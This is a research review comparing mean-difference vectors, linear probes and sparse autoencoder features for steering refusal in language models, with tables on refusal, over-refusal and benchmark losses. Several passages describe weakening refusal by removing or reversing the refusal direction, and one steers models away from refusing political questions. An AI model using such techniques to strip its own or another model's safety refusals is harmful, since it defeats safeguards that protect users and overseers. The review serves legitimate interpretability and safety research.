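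A third concept in the same study is closer to refusal. The models answered 4,000 factual questions and could say "I don't know". The researchers then computed directions that separated the questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts from the rest. The model abstained on most of the questions in the first group, so the mean difference mainly contrasted abstaining with answering correctly, which resembles a contrast between refused and answered prompts.

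At the same divergence on neutral text, they compared how often each direction turned an uncertain wrong answer into an abstention. These are the increases in percentage points:

| Model | Mean difference | Probe | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 32 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 28 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 18 | 1 |

Here the probe was clearly weaker only in Llama. One reason may be that the best probes for this concept had a λ of 3τ to 32τ, which made them closer to the mean difference. Steering with the mean difference also made the models abstain on some questions they had answered correctly, 7% of them in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 1% in Gemma. This effect, the counterpart of over-refusal, was small relative to the gain. The researchers tested this steering at only one layer per model, less thoroughly than they tested truthfulness and sentiment. The result still suggests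 that a probe for refusal could steer nearly as well as a mean difference in some models.

The study also found that probes and steering vectors transfer differently between models. The researchers used neutral text to fit a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's, and another map N in the reverse direction. A steering vector v is a displacement, so it becomes Mv in model B. A probe with weights w scores activations, so using it in B requires mapping B's activations back to A, which is equivalent to using the weights Nᵀw. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of model B's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Part of that loss may come from imperfect maps, and an AUROC near its maximum has little room to fall. Even so, a transferred probe that detects refusal in a second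 model would be weak evidence that a transferred steering vector works there.

### Probes, averages and optimized vectors for correct reasoning

A direction can also detect a concept well even when no version of it is useful for steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model to play a numbers game. The model had to combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, writing out each attempt and backtracking at dead ends. Its final answers were correct about 71% of the time.

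Linear probes on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the written search. The team then tried to make the model reason better with three kinds of vector. The first was the probe's weights and the second was the mean difference between correct and incorrect attempts. For the third, they kept the model fixed and adjusted a vector v by gradient descent, so that adding it made a correct final answer more probable:

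minimize over v: −log P(correct answer | h + v)

This third vector is a useful control because it is trained directly for the effect of adding it. If it worked and the other two failed, the problem would be how those two were computed.

None of the three directions helped reliably. The team compared answers to the same 256 problems with and without steering, in many configurations. In the configurations that corrected the most answers, the mean difference fixed five wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones, while the optimized vector fixed five and spoiled three. The probe, added at all 22 of the model's attention heads, fixed three and spoiled seven. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so these results do not show that the probe was worse than the others.

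The failure of the optimized vector suggests that the task itself is hard to steer. The right next step differs between problems, so a fixed vector cannot supply it, even if the activations show whether the search is going well. Refusal does not have this difficulty, since adding one vector made all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models refuse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a high AUROC does not guarantee control, but it is little help in choosing a source for a refusal vector.

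Nwadike and colleagues computed a separate direction at each type of token in the written search and compared them. In every part of the model they examined, the mean differences were more similar to one another than the probe weights were. This secondary finding may carry over to refusal steering, which often adds one vector at every token and so should work better with a direction that changes less between positions.

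### Tests with harmful prompts

There is little direct evidence on using probe weights to steer refusal. No published study seems to have added a probe's weight vector and a difference-of-means vector to a model's activations, each at a strength that causes equal side effects, and counted refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Pham and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They computed a discriminant and a mean difference in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 27B, scaled both to length 1, and tested how much they could weaken refusal by pushing in the opposite direction or by removing the direction. The mean difference had the larger effect in both models. Removing the discriminant barely changed the models' behaviour on harmful prompts, which suggests that ordinary refusals do not depend on that direction.

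Geometry alone could explain the result for removal. If a direction has a cosine similarity of c with the mean difference, removing it leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Sadeghi and Becker found similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 for their probes, so removing the probe directions would leave 89 to 97% of the distance.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the discriminant. Pham and colleagues suggest that covariance estimates need many more samples than they had, which was 128 prompts of each kind in their main experiments. They also used λ = 0.0001 in both models. Gemma models tend to have very large activations, and the team needed a steering strength of 3,500 for the one they tested, so such a small λ probably amounted to no correction. That would put their discriminant at the unreliable end of the family, well past the point where probes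 detect best. An intermediate λ might have done much better. They tested only the weakening of refusal, so their results don't cover over-refusal.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, trained an SVM on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B to separate harmful requests from neutral questions. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the mean difference from the same prompts, which is higher than for the truthfulness and sentiment probes. However, they had only ten prompts per group and 3,584-dimensional activations. They acknowledge that any linear classifier can separate so few examples perfectly, so the similarity probably depends a good deal on which prompts they chose. They steered with the mean difference and used the SVM's weights only to measure angles, so the weights' effect on refusal is untested.

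Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found a harm direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B that perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts (AUROC of 1). But at the best steering setting, it also made the model refuse 40% of harmless prompts.

Steering with probe weights can make replies safer. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes in Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. They read the output of the attention part of each layer, where probes did slightly better than in the residual stream. They then combined the 55 weight vectors into the single direction that they most had in common, using singular value decomposition, and steered with it at five layers:

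h' = ‖h‖ (h − αv) / ‖h − αv‖

The rescaling keeps the activation's length constant, so only its direction changes. On 100 harmful requests, steering at the best setting raised the share of safe replies from 89% to 100%, with a small loss of accuracy on MMLU.

It is unclear whether this was refusal steering. The team used the harm classifier Llama Guard 3, which does not separate refusals from other safe replies. The minus sign in the formula suggests a push away from harm, while Arditi and colleagues produced refusals by pushing towards the average activation for harmful prompts. But singular value decomposition leaves a direction's sign arbitrary, so the push could have been towards harm unless the team fixed the sign separately. The team also did not measure refusals of harmless requests in their main steering tests.

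The 55 probes were also less specific than their labels suggest. In nearly every layer, one shared direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. The team takes this as a sign that harm has a simple structure in the model. But each probe was trained to distinguish ten prompts about one kind of harm from ten everyday instructions, and if all 55 used the same instructions, the overlap alone would make their weights more alike. The probes' accuracy was 90% on held-out prompts from the same collections but only 65% on other datasets.

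After removing each probe's direction from the activations, Shah and colleagues could still train highly accurate new probes. The first set of weights was therefore only one of several directions that separated the groups, and training a probe does not favour the direction that controls whether the model refuses.

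## Direct comparisons of the three sources

AxBench compares mean differences, probes and SAE features, but on general concepts such as landmarks and programming errors. The most detailed comparison on refusal itself covers only mean differences and SAE features.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) steered Gemma 2 2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a language model's descriptions of features in Gemma Scope's SAEs. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary replies served as the contrast.

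The team computed the mean difference and trained the probe on all tokens of these examples. The basic SAE method chose the feature whose description matched the concept, without using any examples. A second SAE method used the examples to find the feature that best separated the two sets.

To measure steering, the team added each vector while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

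score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. The team tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and reported the score on five others. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
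| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Excessive steering strength is probably not the cause of the gap, because the team chose each strength using a score that penalizes damage to the reply. The result fits what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness when they compared directions at equal side effects. Similarly, the SAE method that chose its feature with labelled examples was much better at detection than the other SAE method but slightly worse at steering.

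All three sources steered badly. The lowest score a reply can get without a zero on any part is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least 76% of the replies steered with a mean difference got a zero on some part. For the probe, at least 90% did. Mean differences beat SAE features at the earlier layer of each model (0.297 against 0.177 and 0.322 against 0.191), but only slightly at the later layer (0.178 against 0.151 and 0.158 against 0.140).

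Wu and colleagues also trained vectors directly on the example replies, adjusting each one so that it detected the concept and, when added, made those replies more probable. These vectors averaged 0.543, more than twice the score of the mean differences. The low scores for the three sources therefore come at least partly from how researchers compute the vectors.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914. Vocabulary alone was enough to detect most of the concepts. SAE features were at a particular disadvantage because their automatic descriptions can be wrong or shallow. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the poor SAE result.

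AxBench's steering score also suits topics better than refusal, because it rewards replies that include the concept while still following the instruction. A vector that made Gemma refuse an ordinary instruction would presumably lose points for not following it, however well the vector represented refusal. The instructions are mostly harmless, so the benchmark cannot measure whether a vector makes a model refuse harmful requests more than safe ones.

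### Better ways of choosing SAE features

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs by relying on poor feature descriptions. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with features matched to Stack Exchange tags, the results came close to AxBench's scores for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 in that model, three to four times the scores of AxBench's SAE features. Prompting still did better than the matched features.

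The comparison with LoRA uses results from two different sets of concepts. AxBench tested LoRA on descriptions of SAE features, some of which are awkward to express in a reply, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards simple topics such as baseball. Prompting also scored higher on the simple topics than on AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might have done so too. Easier topics probably don't fully explain the result, though, because SAE steering nearly closed its gap with prompting on the concept part of the score.

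Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 20 steering strengths, from 100 to 575, and chose one separately for each feature. They present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used a single strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they selected the strength separately for each concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement. Which features Jørgensen and Hansen used seems to matter more. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts without checking whether the features worked.

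Their result is a good reason not to treat AxBench's SAE scores as the best that SAE features can do. It is weaker evidence on whether SAE features beat mean differences, because they did not compute mean differences for the same tags. A mean difference could use the same labelled posts and might also do better on simple topics. They tested only topics, so it is unknown whether their selection method would help as much with refusal.

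Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* that selection matters a lot. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five types and six sparsity levels in each of three models, and scored their steering with AxBench's method. To measure interpretability, they had a judge model describe each feature from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it.

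SAEs with more interpretable features tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.298). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A clear description of a refusal feature is therefore a poor guide to how well the feature steers.

The team then looked for features that change the model's confidence in its next token:

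ΔC = log p − log p′

Here p is the probability of the model's most likely next token without the intervention, and p′ is the same quantity with the feature amplified. If the top token's probability rises from 50% to 90%, ΔC is about −0.59. The team kept features with large changes in either direction and compared them with features chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Confidence change |
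|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by confidence change at least doubled the score in every model. It beat the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

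The score for Gemma 2 9B comes from layer 20, where AxBench's mean differences scored 0.322. Selection changes which concepts enter the average, so these scores don't show that well-chosen SAE features are nearly as good as mean differences. When the team dropped features that steered badly, it also dropped their concepts, while AxBench's mean differences were scored on every concept on the list. The team also used steering scores to pick the best group of features from each SAE. Someone who wants a refusal vector cannot switch to an easier concept, so the gain from selecting features could be much smaller for refusal. A feature could also change the model's confidence greatly without making it refuse.

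### One SAE feature against a mean difference

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ran both methods on the same tasks. The mean difference contrasted prompts that included an instruction, or worked examples for maths, with the same prompts without them. The SAE features were those that ranked among the most active at the last token only when the instruction or examples were present. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, with the best single feature for each task. The formatting results are from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and the maths results from base models:

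| Task | Mean difference | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| Lowercase text | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Uppercase text | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| SVAMP (simpler maths), Gemma 2 2B | 42.2 | 43.5 |
| SVAMP, Gemma 2 9B | 56.0 | 70.8 |

Neither method is better overall. The abstract reports that SAEs did better on maths and equally well on formatting, but the mean difference did better on GSM8K in the larger model and far better on JSON. When the task was to include particular words, Xie could not find a suitable SAE feature, because almost the same features were active with and without the instruction.

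On maths, the vectors may have done little more than change the first word of the answer. Steering with the mean difference made the larger model start its GSM8K answers with "First". When Xie supplied that word without steering, accuracy was 58.2%, almost the same as with steering. Accuracy with the SAE feature was similarly close to the 51.6% that Xie got by supplying "to". On SVAMP, steering with the mean difference and supplying "First" both lowered the larger model's accuracy below its unsteered 64.7%.

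Adding the SAE feature at a constant high strength made the smaller model repeat "Since" over and over. Xie therefore reduced the strength during the reply:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t counts generated tokens from zero, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. With ω = 1 and k = 3, a starting strength of 600 drops to 75 at the second token and below 1 by the ninth. This schedule may suit refusal, since a model that begins "I cannot help" usually carries on refusing. But Xie did not test refusal, and the schedule makes the maths results hard to compare with studies that steer every token equally.

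For formatting, Xie used a constant strength of 2 for the mean difference and 200 for the SAE feature. The SAE steering vector was not necessarily 100 times as large, because the mean difference keeps its natural length while an SAE direction normally has length 1.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares mean differences with SAE features on refusal itself. It divides refusals into eleven categories. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model is not qualified to give. Four others cover requests beyond the model's abilities (such as transcribing audio), questions that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, and requests that have no definite answer. The paper labels the last category, which comes from XSTest, "over-refusal", although the category's direction appears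 to contrast XSTest's unsafe prompts with safe ones.

The direction for each category was a mean difference computed from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosine similarities between the eleven directions were 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Directions computed from repeated samples of a single category had average similarities of at least 0.95, so the differences between categories are much larger than the sampling noise.

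A similarity of about 0.5 is weak evidence that two directions share a refusal component. Ten of the eleven directions use harmless prompts from the same pool, which raises their similarity, as the shared average did for Maskey and colleagues' two vectors.

The steering test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. The baseline rates of refusal (on harmful prompts) and over-refusal (on harmless prompts) were therefore both 50%. In separate runs, the researchers added each category's mean difference and the average decoder direction of the ten SAE features they had selected for that category. They labelled the replies with the WildGuard classifier, which matched the human label on 96.3% of the XSTest replies where their annotators agreed with one another.

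Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then the over-refusal rate on harmless ones, at the strengths the study reports as its main results:

| Category | Gemma, mean | Gemma, SAE | Llama, mean | Llama, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats model as a person | 100 / 97 | 94 / 95 | 88 / 85 | 68 / 81 |
| Incomplete | 92 / 94 | 89 / 81 | 65 / 70 | 77 / 95 |
| No definite answer | 96 / 93 | 96 / 84 | 97 / 93 | 88 / 100 |
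| Beyond model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 71 / 65 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 98 |
| Safety (CoCoNot) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 94 / 100 |
| Safety (WildGuard) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Crime | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 59 / 98 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 96 |
| Inappropriate topics | 100 / 100 | 100 / 95 | 99 / 98 | 95 / 99 |
| Unqualified advice | 100 / 100 | 97 / 86 | 100 / 100 | 83 / 100 |
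| XSTest | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 |

Refusal and over-refusal rose together with every vector in the table. The researchers conclude that any refusal direction, from either source, works like a single control for making the model refuse more. Directions built from random SAE features had much weaker and less regular effects, so not just any added vector produces this result. In Qwen 7B, where they tested only mean differences, ten directions raised both rates to at least 90%, but with the direction for incomplete requests the rates were 50% and 47%.

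The SAE directions look slightly more specific than the mean differences in Gemma and clearly less specific in Llama. On average, refusal exceeded over-refusal by about 5 percentage points with Gemma's SAE directions and by almost nothing with its mean differences. With Llama's SAE directions, over-refusal exceeded refusal in ten of the eleven categories, with an average gap of 11 points across all eleven. The crime direction made Llama refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

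Another weakness of the Llama comparison is that the researchers took the mean differences from Llama 3 8B but used SAEs made for Llama 3.1 8B, a later version. They also used layer 16 for the mean differences and a late layer for the SAE features. Either mismatch could have made the SAE directions look worse.

Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a true rate of 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a difference of two or three points between cells means very little. For incomplete requests in Gemma at the same strength, the study reports 92% refusal and 94% over-refusal in one table, but 98% and 88% in another. The order of the two rates reverses, so gaps of about six points are also unreliable.

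### What happens at lower strengths

Most of these rates are too close to 100% to separate the vectors, but an appendix to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports weaker steering too. These are the rates for four categories in Gemma, again with refusal first:

| Category | Mean, 10 | Mean, 30 | Mean, 60 | SAE, 10 | SAE, 30 | SAE, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 64 / 49 | 72 / 57 | 97 / 86 |
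| Crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 50 | 79 / 59 | 100 / 97 |
| Inappropriate topics | 93 / 21 | 99 / 60 | 100 / 99 | 62 / 47 | 77 / 49 | 100 / 95 |
| Incomplete | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 58 / 52 | 66 / 55 | 89 / 81 |

The SAE direction's apparent advantage for unqualified advice disappears in this comparison. At its highest strength, the SAE direction gave 97% refusal and 86% over-refusal. The mean difference did no worse at a strength of 30, with 98% refusal and 82% over-refusal. The main results compared a mean difference well past saturation with an SAE direction that had not quite reached it. The strengths are not equivalent across the two directions, because the mean difference has length 1 while the average of ten decoder directions is shorter.

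At the lowest strength, the mean differences look far better than any SAE direction, with at least 93% refusal and less than 30% over-refusal in these four categories. But the over-refusal rates are suspiciously low. Over-refusal should start at 50%, so a rate of 20% would mean that adding a refusal vector made the model answer at least 30 harmless prompts it had previously refused. The SAE over-refusal rates at a strength of 10 are near the expected 50%. Perhaps the sweep over mean differences used different prompts, on which the unsteered model made few mistakes. Until the researchers explain the starting point, the table cannot establish that mean differences are more specific.

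Comparisons among the mean differences are safer because they share the same starting point, whatever it was in the sweep. Six of Gemma's eleven directions had an over-refusal rate of 65 to 71% at one of the tested strengths, and their refusal rates at that strength were all between 95% and 100%. The XSTest direction and those for crime and hate speech reached that range at a strength of 30, while those for questions about the model as a person, requests beyond its abilities and requests with no definite answer needed 60. These results support the idea of a common trade-off better than the saturated results do.

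The effects of Llama's mean-difference directions varied more at low strength. At a strength of 1.0, the direction for crime raised refusal from 44% to 60% and over-refusal from 26% to 31%, while the direction for incomplete requests raised refusal by only 2 points and over-refusal by 4. Directions from safety prompts may therefore have an advantage on harmful requests that is no longer visible once refusal saturates. These figures also call for caution, because the unsteered rates of 44% and 26% differ from the intended 50% and imply an accuracy of 59%, whereas the table gives 71%.

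Stronger steering did not always produce more refusals. In Llama, raising the strength of the SAE direction for incomplete requests from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 97% to 77%, while over-refusal stayed near 95%. Refusal of harmful prompts probably fell because the replies had started to break down and no longer read as refusals. The researchers describe refusals as rising steadily with strength, which is true for Gemma's SAE directions but not for all of Llama's.

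The strongest evidence for an SAE direction in these data comes from inappropriate topics in Gemma, where steering at a strength of 30 raised refusal from 50% to 77% and left over-refusal at 49%. This is one of 33 combinations of category and strength, so chance may have made it look better than it is. The experiment would be worth repeating with a larger test set and a mean-difference direction tuned to the same 77% refusal rate.

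### Different wording from different directions

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the eleven directions differed more in how the model refused than in how often it refused. When Gemma was steered with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, it replied to a question about stealing from an old lady that an AI is not capable of stealing money. With the direction from incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand.

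A judge model classified the reasons given for refusals, using 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, every refusal cited the model's limitations under the direction from questions about the model as a person, and safety or ethics under the direction for unqualified advice. The effect was weaker in other models. Under the first direction, safety was the most common reason in both Llama and Qwen.

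They also tested whether the style came from the topic of the prompts. They rewrote prompts to keep the topic but change the expected reason for refusing, then recomputed the direction. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited its limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the style by only 4 to 7 replies, and two did not shift it in the intended way. The reason for refusing therefore influences the direction, but only one of the six tests shows this clearly.

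Khindkar and Povarova found a similar effect with SAE features alone. They clamped 250 features in Gemma 2 9B to their average values on one kind of refused prompt. Clamping features for harmful content made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions (16%) and call learning Spanish potentially dangerous. Clamping features for questions about the model itself made it refuse 7 of 50 (14%) and explain that a language model cannot personally learn a language. These over-refusal rates are far below those in the eleven-category study, perhaps partly because clamping features to values they normally take changes the model's activations less than adding a vector at a high strength.

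*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) may explain why dissimilar vectors have such similar effects on refusal rates. The researchers compared mean differences with two kinds of trained vector in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They ranked each vector's coordinates by their contribution to steering and kept only the highest-ranked. These coordinates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the vectors acted through largely the same parts of the model. Two vectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity and still share the small part that causes refusals. The study did not include SAE features or probe weights, so it is an open question whether they share that part too.

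### Why removal and amplification give different losses

In published benchmark results, steering with mean differences seems to do much less damage than steering with SAE features, but the whole gap could come from how the vectors were applied. Arditi and colleagues removed a mean-difference direction and found only mild losses on general benchmarks, while O'Brien and colleagues amplified an SAE feature by clamping it at 12 on every token and saw MMLU accuracy fall by almost half.

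Removing the refusal direction from an activation subtracts only the component already present. Suppose an activation has length 50 and extends 2 units along the refusal direction on ordinary text and 10 units on harmful requests. On an exam question, removing the direction changes the activation by 2 units, or 4% of its length. Adding the full mean difference changes it by 8 units, or 16%, and doubling the strength raises this to 32%. The added change is as large on a mathematics problem as on a request for help with a crime, and only the chosen strength limits it.

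The way the directions were selected widens the gap further. Arditi and colleagues limited KL divergence when choosing their direction, which partly explains why the losses from removing it are mild, whereas O'Brien and colleagues picked their main feature for its strong effect on unsafe prompts.

Mean differences also do damage when researchers add them, as Bas and Novak found, or subtract them, as Arditi and colleagues found. In Wu and colleagues' tests, stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score for every method. None of these results is an MMLU or GSM8K score under refusal steering, but they make it unlikely that adding a mean difference is as harmless as removing one.

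SAE features may still cause more damage than mean differences at the same level of refusal. Luo and colleagues report this for adding refusals in Gemma 2 9B, so theirs is the most relevant evidence on capability. Ding and colleagues report that earlier SAE methods either changed too little on disguised harmful requests or seemed safe only because the output had collapsed. However, their main experiments compare SAE methods with one another, so they cannot show whether the problem is specific to SAE features or common to strong steering in general.

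To separate the two, researchers would have to add both kinds of vector at the same layer and tokens, and adjust the strength of each until the model refused the same share of harmful prompts. They would then measure over-refusal and benchmark accuracy. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes refusal and over-refusal rates for both sources but no general benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues ran general benchmarks but did not steer with a mean difference.

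## Combining sources to reduce side effects

Mean differences, SAE features and probes each supply something the others lack. An SAE can break a mean difference into features, the covariance that shapes a probe can correct for irrelevant variation, and a detector can identify which requests need steering. Researchers have tried all these combinations, but few of their tests cover both refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal.

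### Cleaning a mean difference with an SAE

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to filter activations before averaging them. They encode every activation in the contrast set and compute each feature's average on the positive and negative examples. They keep the k features whose averages differ most and set the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds each activation from the remaining features, and the team adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back. The mean difference between the rebuilt activations is then

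r_clean = r − sum over discarded features of (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻)dⱼ

The filter therefore subtracts only the features that differ least between the two sets. Suppose the averages differ by 5 for a refusal feature, 4 for a crime feature and 0.2 for a formality feature. Keeping the two with the largest differences removes formality but leaves crime in the vector. The method can reduce noise, but it cannot correct a contrast set in which refusal and topic are correlated. The filtered vector also keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

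The team tested six behaviours at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts each. These are the increases in the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Plain mean difference | 1,000 features kept | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| AI coordination | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
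| Myopic reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |

For refusal, all four filtered vectors did slightly worse than the plain one. For the other behaviours, the best filtered vector gained 4 to 10 points, but that is a difference of only 2 to 5 prompts, and picking the best of four results favours the filtered vectors by chance. The team measured only whether the intended behaviour appeared, so the experiment cannot show whether filtering reduced side effects.

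Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features by how often they are active. If a feature is active in a share p of one set and q of the other, and m is the average of p and q, its score is

score = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This score is the information, in bits, that the feature gives about which set an example came from. A feature that rises from 1% of examples in one set to 11% in the other scores 0.037, while one that rises from 45% to 55% scores 0.007. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses the simple difference in shares, which is 10 percentage points for both features.

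Morise then builds a vector from the decoder directions, v = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and estimates how far the steered activations would still be from the target text:

J(z) ≈ constant + t·z + ½ zᵀQz

Here t contains the effect of each feature on its own, and Q describes how the effects of different features overlap. The algorithm adds whichever feature lowers J most, recalculates all the weights as z = −Q⁻¹t for the chosen features, and repeats. To limit side effects, it skips any feature that would push the activations too far from a reference text.

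An experiment in Llama 3.1 8B tested whether steering could control the type of question the model asked about a topic, such as one about evidence or alternatives. Morise's vectors beat a reimplementation of the denoising method on six of seven types. The reference text consisted of other questions, so the result gives little evidence about whether the vectors protect unrelated abilities. Fluency still fell at high steering strengths. The comparison did not include refusal, for which ordinary harmless requests would be a natural reference text.

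### Splitting a vector into parts

To remove a confound such as crime, one first has to find it in the vector. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train an SAE for this purpose on differences between activations. In one of their two datasets, the positive examples are unsafe replies and the negative ones are safe replies. They match the activation at each token of an unsafe reply with the most similar activation from the safe replies in the same batch, and subtract. A very small SAE then learns to rebuild these differences:

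difference ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₆d₁₆, with no z below zero

About four of the 16 features are active at a time. The decoder has no offset, so every reconstructed difference is a sum of feature directions. The SAE reconstructions of the mean differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, so the features account for nearly all of each vector's direction.

The team steered with each part and had a language model describe how the replies changed. Some parts of the "unsafe" vector concerned hacking or explosives, but others made the model call a request illegal or unethical, so a vector meant to represent unsafe replies also contained some refusal. To remove a part, the team subtracted the vector's component along it, just as one removes a direction from an activation.

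In a causal test, subtracting a refusal-like part changed how the models responded to harmful requests, mainly at the earlier of the two layers tested. Hiramatsu and colleagues suggest that the same subtraction could remove a topic such as weapons from a refusal vector, and that the refusal parts could be added to a model's activations, but they tested neither use.

The main measure was how consistent a vector's effect is. A judge model named the most prominent concept that steering added to each of 128 replies, and the score was the average similarity between those names. The parts scored higher than the mean difference in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. But language models had already filtered the parts, partly for consistent effects, and that filtering alone could raise the score.

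As a control, the team replaced the SAE's 16 directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and applied the same filter. Only 13 random directions passed across all eight combinations, compared with 36 SAE directions. In the seven combinations where at least one random direction passed, the average scores were 0.24 for the mean difference, 0.30 for the random directions and 0.42 for the SAE directions. Filtering alone therefore accounts for about a third of the SAE directions' gain over the mean difference.

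The parts are also not unique. In one Qwen setting, the number of parts that survived rose from 7 to 33 when the SAE grew from 16 features to 128. Singular value decomposition, a simpler method, gave similarly consistent directions with different meanings. A refusal vector also has to work on requests about many topics, so a narrow, consistent effect isn't always desirable.

### Adjusting a mean difference for covariance

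A covariance adjustment does not require an SAE. *Refusal Steering* computes its ridge vectors with the adjustable discriminant from the section on probes, but estimates the covariance from the answered prompts only. A second version also gives prompts with clearer refusal scores more weight in the averages and the covariance. To compute these scores, which range from −1 to 1, the researchers sample five replies to each prompt, have a judge model label them, and combine the labels.

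They used these vectors mainly to reduce refusals of questions about Chinese politics while keeping refusals of harmful requests. This is a demanding test of specificity, because the two kinds of refusal have to come apart. They computed each vector from a narrow set of about 1,100 questions about China and from a broad set of about 5,200 prompts, which added mathematics, code and general conversation. An automatic search picked the steering settings. Among those that reduced political refusals enough, it chose the one that least changed the probabilities of 128 ordinary answers. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-Next-80B:

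| Prompts and vector | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.4 | 99 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
| Narrow, mean difference | 33.2 | 81 | 95.5 | 72.6 |
| Narrow, ridge | 27.1 | 82 | 95.6 | 71.5 |
| Narrow, weighted mean | 55.0 | 91 | 96.4 | 74.9 |
| Narrow, weighted ridge | 47.4 | 90 | 95.9 | 73.4 |
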